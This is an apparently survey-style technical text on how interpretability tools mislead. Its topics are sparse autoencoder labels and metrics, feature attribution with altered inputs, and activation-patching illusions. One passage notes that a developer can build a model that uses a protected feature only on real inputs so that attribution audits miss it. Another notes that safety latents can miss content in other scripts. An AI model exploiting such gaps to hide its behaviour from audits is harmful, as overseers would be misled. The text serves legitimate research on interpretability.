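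One way to check a label is to have a language model write new texts that match it and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent with the published label "third-person singular verbs". Texts containing such verbs did not activate it, but the word "Hates" in film titles did. Another latent had a label about web development but responded to the programming language Dart. These examples were chosen to illustrate the paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

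In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured the problem across languages. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the words. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B and its public SAEs.

Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. If such a label is right, the latent should also fire on the Serbian translation. These latents missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording, and the gap was larger in later layers. The labels did not indicate this limit. A safety team that relied on a latent labelled "violent content" could therefore miss violent content in Serbian.

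The factor of four is an upper bound, because Karne selected latents that had already fired on the English original, so they were less likely to miss its rewordings. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, where the latents missed Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Latin even though the words were identical.

Many of the dictionary's latents follow meaning across languages, though a latent's label doesn't show how far it does so. The sets of latents active on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

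### Why explained variance gives no warning

Explained variance is the most common measure of an SAE's quality, but it may not fall sharply when concepts are missing from the SAE's dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that a single direction can dominate the measure. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first. These values help the model direct its attention and carry little information about the text. They are so large that up to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations can lie along one direction, the first principal component.

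If w is the share of variance along this component, then

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Suppose w is 0.999, and an SAE reproduces the component perfectly but misses 33 percent of everything else. The total is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.33 = 0.00033

so the explained variance is about 99.97 percent. An SAE that reproduced the component and nothing else at all would still reach 99.9 percent. The example closely matches the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96 percent of the total variance and left 33.0 percent of the rest unexplained.

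On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions that partly overlapped with the component. The combination of latents differed between training runs. Researchers rank latents by deleting each one and measuring the damage to the model, and these latents dominated the top of those rankings. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second training run.

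To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Replacing the original activation with the reconstruction also harmed the model up to 44 percent less.

Reconstruction improved less in most models. The error outside the component fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the others. Even in Qwen, about 22 percent of the remaining variance was unexplained. The fix makes the quality figure more accurate and the important latents more repeatable, but it doesn't add missing concepts to the dictionary.

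This problem barely affects the reported figures for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the unexplained share outside the component was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total unexplained share. The ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded extremely long activation vectors from training, and when Delisle and Tan left out about 0.8 percent of activations on the same principle, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Figures for the same dictionary can therefore differ greatly depending on which tokens the evaluation includes.

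### Dictionaries that reconstruct well with the wrong latents

An SAE can also explain much of the variance with directions that match almost none of the real concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this on artificial activations whose true directions were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

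A BatchTopK SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match). JumpReLU SAEs did about as badly. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because its strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

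A dictionary with the wrong directions can still reconstruct activations because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly densely. The nearest of 3,200 random directions to any activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so it captures about 12 percent of the squared length. Repeating this on what remains until 20 directions are in use would leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8 percent, of the squared length. An SAE's encoder chooses latents less efficiently than this, but a reconstruction of 0.67 doesn't require the true directions.

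In a more realistic version, some directions appeared far more often than others. Each SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Concepts from an unfamiliar domain are likely to be rare in the training corpus, so they are the concepts a dictionary is most likely to lack.

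Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with versions that could learn very little. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs performed almost as well as the ordinary ones. For BatchTopK, language models' descriptions of the latents predicted with 88 percent accuracy when the latents would fire, compared with 90 percent for the ordinary SAE. For JumpReLU, explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary SAE.

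This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to it. Two random directions typically have a cosine close to zero. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score on a test of editing facts through the latents fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. The frozen baseline still matched the trained SAE on a test that picks the single best latent for a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, but they do not conclude that SAEs never learn them.

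### What the standard benchmark measures

Developers often compare SAEs using SAEBench, a set of tests that measure more than reconstruction. Chanin audited six of its measures, partly with artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so by design about 12,000 concepts had no latent. A good measure should score better SAEs higher on concepts they cover and show no such pattern on concepts they lack.

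Targeted probe perturbation failed this check. It trains a probe for each of several related classes, deletes the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures whether the other probes are less affected. With 100 latents deleted, its scores had a rank correlation with dictionary quality of 0.46 for covered concepts and 0.75 for missing ones. With the default of 10, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.42.

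Spurious correlation removal did badly too. It trains a probe on data in which two concepts always coincide, as in the (a, 3b) example, then deletes the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much less the probe confuses the two. At its default setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 latents were deleted from SAEs for a real model, Gemma-2-2B, both measures gave lower scores as the SAEs trained longer. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

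Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a concept, did much better. With four latents, its correlation with dictionary quality was 0.76 for single covered concepts and 0.23 for missing ones. But the test is so easy that mediocre dictionaries score about as well as good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was over 99 percent accurate on covered concepts, although the average cosine between the latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure in the audit, but it still distinguished variants of the same design poorly.

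Chanin could not check the benchmark's test of labels in this way, because artificial concepts have no names for a label to match. Repeated runs of that test on a real SAE gave almost the same score (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004), but that consistency is weak evidence about unfamiliar material. Karne points out that such tests compare a label with the kind of text it came from, and don't check whether it still fits when the same content appears in another language or script.

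## Feature attribution and the altered inputs it relies on

Probes and SAEs can fail when they are applied to text that differs from the text they were fitted on. Most feature attribution methods avoid this problem because they require no fitting. They run the model on altered copies of a single input, with words deleted, image patches blacked out or numbers replaced. The user doesn't see these copies, and many of them could never occur in real data.

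Feature attribution methods that alter inputs rely on the missing-feature assumption, which is that the model responds to an altered input as if the removed information were simply missing. This assumption can fail, and activation patching has a similar problem with the states it alters inside the model.

### Three ways to score a feature

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x with d features, which may be tokens, pixels or columns of a table. For a language model, the output is usually the probability or log-probability of one answer.

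The deletion method described earlier is a form of occlusion, which removes or replaces one feature at a time:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that occlusion in a language model can also mask a span of several tokens. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "film" leaves "The was not good", so the score for "film" also includes the effect of the broken grammar on the model's output.

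Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in output when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could be added.

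A model can't run on an input with missing features, so v(S) needs a rule for filling in the features outside S. One rule takes them from a fixed baseline, such as a row of zeros. Another takes them from other rows of the dataset, regardless of the values of the features in S. The second rule relies on the feature-independence assumption, that any combination of individually normal values is also normal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. A real row might be (2, 3, 6), but filling in the third column from another row could give (2, 3, −1), which is unlike any row the model was trained on.

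Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

For text, the baseline often replaces each token's embedding with zeros, as Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Noiser*. Halfway along the path from the baseline to the actual input, every number in each embedding is half its usual value, and the resulting embedding generally matches no token in the vocabulary.

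The baseline assumption is that x′ represents an absence of information. With a black image as the baseline, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel scores zero even if the model depends on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters for the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but a heat map doesn't show which baseline produced it.

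### A wrong explanation that adds up

Shapley values and integrated gradients both come with a sum check. The scores must add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline. A small example shows why passing this check says little about whether the scores make sense. The model is

f = x₁ + 10·x₂·(1 − x₁)

and in real data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, either both 0 or both 1.

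| Input (x₁, x₂) | Occurs in real data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 |
| (0, 1) | No | 10 |

On every real input, the output equals x₁. To explain the output at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline, one adds the features in both possible orders:

- **x₁ first:** the output goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1, so x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 0.
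- **x₂ first:** the output goes from 0 to 10 and then back to 1, so x₂ contributes 10 and x₁ contributes −9.

The averages are −4 for x₁ and +5 for x₂, which add up to the correct output, 1, so the check passes. A user would conclude that x₁ pushes the output down, although in real data the output is higher whenever x₁ is 1.

The check can't detect this, because the intermediate outputs cancel within each order. If the 10 in the model were some other number c, the scores would be 1 − c/2 and c/2, which add up to 1 for any c. With c = 1,000, they would be −499 and +500. Both scores depend on c, but the model's outputs on real inputs don't, so neither training nor testing on real data constrains it.

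The other methods do no better. Integrated gradients also gives −4 and +5, and occlusion with zeros gives −9 and 0. Filling in absent features from real rows helps only partly. If the two real inputs are equally common, the Shapley values become −2 and +2.5, which correctly add up to the difference between the output (1) and the average output (0.5).

### How much damage does deletion do?

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real model, so a common test deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this test confuses the effect of losing information with the effect of giving the model images unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and the accuracy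 of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and much of the original collapse came from the unfamiliar look of the images. The comparison can't exactly separate this effect from the loss of information, because a retrained network may learn to use pixels that the original network ignored.

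Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from both training and test images, trained five classifiers from scratch, and measured accuracy. Removing important pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random selection. Without retraining, these methods had appeared to work. Two other methods, which combine scores from 15 noisy copies of the image by averaging the squared scores or taking their variance, did much better than random.

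Retraining also has a weakness, because the classifier being tested is no longer the one the scores were computed for. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) also found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing a map of scores in ways that add no information about the model can often improve its ROAR result. They traced this to ROAR's bias toward blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two methods that did best in their tests tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the bias may account for some of the difference in results.

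### Filling in only what could occur

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested Shapley values on artificial data where the right explanation was known. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1 percent of the points, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector identified these outliers with 100 percent accuracy, and a correct explanation should give the first five features the five highest scores.

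When the researchers filled in absent features with values from other data points, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Filling them in this way mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which turned ordinary points into outliers. The detector was right about every real point, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanations were wrong.

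Their alternative is to average only over inputs that could occur given the features already present:

v(S) = average of f(x′) over inputs x′ that match x on every feature in S

Frye and colleagues call these values on-manifold, where the manifold is the set of inputs that real data can produce. Values computed with the earlier rules are off-manifold. On the artificial data, on-manifold values had a far lower error rate.

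Computing them is harder, because a dataset may contain few or no other rows that match x on several features. One solution is to train a second network that sees an input with some features hidden and predicts the original model's output on the full input. On handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues found that the squared error of such predictions was 0.0448 with off-manifold filling-in and 0.0121 with the second network. But the second network is also a fitted model and can be wrong without any visible sign. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) likewise notes that when a method estimates the distribution of the absent features, the estimator's errors carry over into the scores.

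### Correcting the output instead of the input

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the altered inputs as they are and correct the model's response to them. In their example, a model recognises a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes its answer to "healthy", even though the tumour is still fully visible. Occlusion would wrongly attribute the tumour diagnosis to those parts.

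A systematic shift of this kind is called missingness bias. If p_c is the share of full inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of altered inputs, then

bias = Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

The bias is zero when the model splits altered inputs between the classes in the same proportions as full inputs. If a model splits full inputs evenly between two classes, a bias of 0.170 means that it splits altered inputs about 78 to 22.

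The correction, MCal, replaces the model's list of raw class scores, z, with Wz + b. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and b so that the corrected scores for an altered input favour the class the model chose for the full input. The model doesn't change, and with two classes there are only six numbers to fit. The researchers recommend a separate correction for each fraction of features removed, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

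MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the image datasets, it reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088, which corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43. Filling the gaps with the average colour reduced the bias only to 0.097, and redesigning the model so it could skip missing patches reduced it only to 0.150. Retraining the whole model worked better than MCal on the brain scans. On one of the tables, the model's built-in handling of missing values raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213, while MCal nearly eliminated it.

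A low bias doesn't guarantee good explanations, because the measure compares only class totals. If deletion changed ten tumour predictions to healthy and ten healthy predictions to tumour, the bias would be zero. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal improved feature rankings on the brain scans for both SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. But their test also deletes features, and the scores describe the corrected model instead of the original.

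### Preferences that have nothing to do with the task

A working attribution method should not itself favor particular words or positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods on two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, which they trained on 20-token sequences with random labels. Since no token or position carries information about the label, each should receive the highest score equally often. They measured the distance from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs.

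| Method | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Token bias: BERT | Token bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

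The position figures come from sequences of full stops and commas, and the token figures from sequences of many different punctuation marks. Some of the bias may come from the models, which can learn arbitrary patterns when trained on noise. But the methods differ widely on the same model, so they must introduce some of the bias too.

Altered inputs can't fully explain the bias. The plain gradient, which measures the effect of only tiny changes to the real input, was the most biased method, while integrated gradients, which uses inputs all the way from an artificial baseline to the real one, was among the least biased. Two standard checks, which delete either the highest-scoring token or everything else, gave results close to zero for every method and did not reveal the bias.

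Kamp and colleagues also tested a task the models could solve almost perfectly, recognising statements about cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders, so the most important sentence should appear equally often in each position. The remaining position bias was small; for ModernBERT on texts with causal statements, it was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP. The large biases may therefore mainly affect models that have learned little.

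### Speech

Attribution was unreliable for speech models even when their accuracy was nearly perfect. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of the speech model wav2vec2, with different random seeds, to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity or the intent of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99 percent on every task. For each recording, they took the 20 percent of the input with the highest attribution scores and compared it between pairs of copies. Random scores would overlap by about 20 percent.

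With four attribution methods, the overlap was mostly below 60 percent, and LIME was barely above chance in most cases. Three of the methods used silence as the baseline. Summing the fine-grained scores within each word did not help. Results were acceptable only when the researchers silenced whole words at a time, and only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words.

The study assumes that nine equally accurate copies rely on the same parts of a recording. That is plausible for recognizing commands but doubtful for identifying a speaker, whose voice leaves clues throughout the recording, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the copies. Either way, a user who examined one copy would see a clear pattern of highlights and couldn't tell that another copy would give a different one.

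### Repeated facts in a prompt

Prompts for language models often state the same fact more than once, for example when a search tool retrieves overlapping documents. If two passages both contain the answer, deleting either one changes little because the other remains. Occlusion can then score both near zero, although deleting both would change the model's answer.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied repetition using GPT-2 and a dataset of questions about short passages. For a prompt with an instruction, three passages and a question, the deletion method assigned 92 percent of the credit to the question, 8 percent to one passage, and none to the instruction or the other two passages. Deleting the question leaves the model with nothing to answer, so the original answer becomes unlikely whatever the passages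 contain. The question's score therefore reflects the broken prompt as much as the question's content.

Their alternative, RISE, gives each part of the prompt credit only for information that the other parts don't supply. In the same example, it gave the question almost no credit and divided the rest among the instruction and the passages. But it doesn't solve the problem of repeated facts. By its definition, two exact copies of a passage both score zero, even if the model can't answer without at least one of them.

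The measurements don't show a clear improvement either. One index measures how much duplication distorts the scores, with lower values being better. RISE scored 0.50 and deletion 0.73, but attention weights, a simpler baseline, scored 0.29. In a separate test on 30 examples, RISE and deletion had identical results.

Another approach is to alter the input less. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add random noise to one token's embedding at a time, using the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged whichever token is altered. A token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer. On prompts about well-known facts, this method's average faithfulness score across six language models was 1.81, compared with 0.46 for occlusion and 0.48 for integrated gradients. These figures are logarithms of the improvement over random scores. The faithfulness test also corrupts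 embeddings, which may favour a method that does the same. Small noise also doesn't guarantee a realistic input, because the altered embedding still matches no real token.

### Should scores follow the data or the model?

On-manifold values avoid impossible inputs, but they can also fail silently. A second model, g = x₁, never uses x₂ but gives the same output as f on every real input. The table compares Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1), with absent features filled in from real data.

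| Model | Off-manifold values | On-manifold values |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ + 10·x₂·(1 − x₁) | −2 and +2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| g = x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

For g, the on-manifold values give half the credit to a feature the model ignores, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. These values are also the same for f and g. If the data changed and (0, 1) began to occur, f would return 10 and g would return 0, and only the off-manifold values give any sign of this difference.

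Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used real data to train a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. On-manifold values credited body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it correlates with the features that were. Telling a patient that body mass index raised the predicted risk would misinform them about the model, though perhaps not about health.

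Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold scores depends on the purpose. They simulated loan applicants who changed their highest-scoring features to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the features were chosen by off-manifold scores. In a second experiment, they used real gene measurements and made 40 of 1,000 genes determine a simulated drug response. On-manifold scores found more of the 40 genes.

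The loan result is weak evidence about complex models, because the model tested was a logistic regression. In a logistic regression, a given change in a feature shifts the predicted log-odds by the same amount on every input, including impossible ones. This is not guaranteed in a neural network. The test also changes one feature while holding the others fixed, which is how off-manifold scores define a feature's effect.

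Feature attribution can mislead an audit for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then adjusted it so that switching the recorded sex alone had little effect on the output. The adjusted model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Its off-manifold score for sex was zero, but its on-manifold score was similar to the original model's. The zero fairly describes how the adjusted model uses the sex column, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the model's decisions no longer depended on sex, since nearly all of them were unchanged.

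A dishonest developer can build a model that uses a protected feature on real inputs but not on the altered ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that such models also cause errors in two common tests of explanations, which alter features and measure the change in output. One test failed to identify the correct explanation in 3 of 10 comparisons, and the other failed in 7 of 10.

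On-manifold scores can also mislead an auditor because they depend on which features the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, where A's score is the average of its contribution alone and its contribution after B. Adding an exact copy of B changes the weights on those contributions from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3, although no prediction changes. Two honest audits of the same model could therefore report different scores for A.

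One proposed solution gives credit to causes before their effects, so a copy of B gets none. This requires knowing which feature causes which, and Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the user knows.

People who read explanations may not prefer the more realistic method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value. The version they rated clearest fills in each absent feature independently of all the others, which makes impossible inputs more common.

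## Activation patching and internal states the model never reaches

Activation patching changes numbers inside the model and leaves the prompts intact, so it avoids the broken sentences that deleting words produces. But the model then continues from a state that a researcher assembled, which perhaps no prompt would produce.

### The steps of an experiment

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how to find where a model recalls a landmark's location:

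1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves one activation.
2. In the altered run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces its activation with the saved one.
4. The researcher compares the three outputs.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives a common formula for the comparison:

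score = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Suppose the log-odds of Paris over Rome are +4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and +2 in the patched run. Patching the activation restores 6 of the 8 units of difference, so the score is 0.75.

A whole activation carries many kinds of information, and researchers often want to change only one. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class averages, the same direction that a difference-of-means probe uses:

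patched activation = h + (mean for class A − mean for class B)

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction instead. If v is a direction of length 1, h is the activation in the run being patched and h′ is the activation from the other run, then

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

This replaces the component along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Training freezes the model and adjusts v until the patched runs give the answers the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs that give those answers. DAS can also use several directions, and the variant Boundless DAS learns how many to use.

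Anyone who uses these experiments to draw conclusions about how the model normally works relies on the realistic-state assumption, which is that the model could reach the patched state by itself. Researchers who score circuits by replacing activations with zeros or averages also rely on it.

Copying a whole activation from a real run is the safest kind of patching, but it still mixes activations from two different prompts. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched the activations at the adjective and the verb of short film reviews in the model Pythia-410m. At two layers, the output moved about 20 percent farther than when they switched the entire prompt.

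### Leaving the region of real states

In the disc example from Grant and colleagues, a patch that combines two real states can produce a state outside the disc, at most r√2 from the centre for a disc of radius r. If real states are spread evenly over the disc, just under 10 percent of random pairs produce a state outside it.

Among convex regions, those without gaps or dents, only a box lined up with the axes avoids this problem. If patching never leaves the region of real states, we can start from any real state and replace its coordinates one at a time with values from other real states, and the result will still be in the region. The region must therefore contain every combination of the values that each coordinate takes across real states, and the only convex region that does is a box lined up with the axes. For patches along learned directions at right angles to each other, the box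 has to line up with those directions instead.

Grant and colleagues also measured the departure in language models, using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one set of points must move to match another. They tested three methods:

- mean-difference patching in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers
- SAE reconstructions of 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model
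- Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 patched activations

In all three cases, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. SAE reconstructions always leave something out, so some distance is inevitable for them. Grant and colleagues stress that the measurements show only that the states differ and do not show that conclusions drawn from these methods are wrong.

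### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure from natural states is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer that multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation doesn't change the layer's output, because 1 − 1 and 2 − 2 are both zero. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 7 has no effect, even if 7 never occurs alongside the other numbers in that state.

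Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which this happens. Its state has four numbers, which feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if its units' activations add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B states.

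| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch succeeds both times only because it leaves the natural region, so its success is misleading evidence that the network uses this direction to tell A from B. In case 1, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural state. In case 2, it comes from unit 1. That unit is also active for a natural A state, but here it is active only because h₄ is 0.5, a value h₄ never has in class A. Moving either patched state to the nearest point between the two A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0),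 for which the network answers B.

A patch can also cause changes that the test doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a number c that depends on the context and a third possible answer, C. The network now picks the highest of three scores, with ties going to the earlier letter:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

For the first patched state, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A when c is at most 0.75, so a researcher who tests the patch with c = 0 sees it work. With c = 0.9, the same patch makes the network answer C, which no natural state does until c exceeds 1.25. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every context.

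Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the patch is meant to support. The patch in the table shows that the network contains a pathway that can produce the answer A, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. It doesn't show that the network normally uses that pathway. Even in the matrix example, the patch changes the individual products that cancel, so it is harmless only for claims about the layer's total output.

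### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed how patching along a learned direction v can activate a dormant pathway. For the patch to work, the two prompts must differ along v, and changes along v must affect the output. These two properties can come from separate parts of v. A causally disconnected part differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, while a dormant part can affect the output but hardly varies in normal use.

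Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the second, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had patched h₃. The patch has used the difference in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which never happens in normal use.

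Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little to this. They used DAS to find a direction for the repeated name's position, both in the hidden activations of that feed-forward part and in the residual stream after layer 8.

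The percentages in the first three rows of the table are the average fall in the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A value of 100 percent means the preference is gone, and a negative value means it grew.

| What they patched | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
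| Interchange accuracy of the DAS direction | 4.2% | 74.8% |

In the feed-forward layer, patching one direction appears to have a large effect, although patching the whole activation has almost none. Most of that effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part, which lies in dimensions that later layers ignore. These make up at least three quarters of the total, because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three important attention heads ignore, which changed the effect of patching very little.

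DAS even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the feed-forward weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that training put anything there. Alternatively, the layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely.

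### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these cases reflect how networks distribute information and are not illusions, because natural activations need not avoid directions that later layers ignore.

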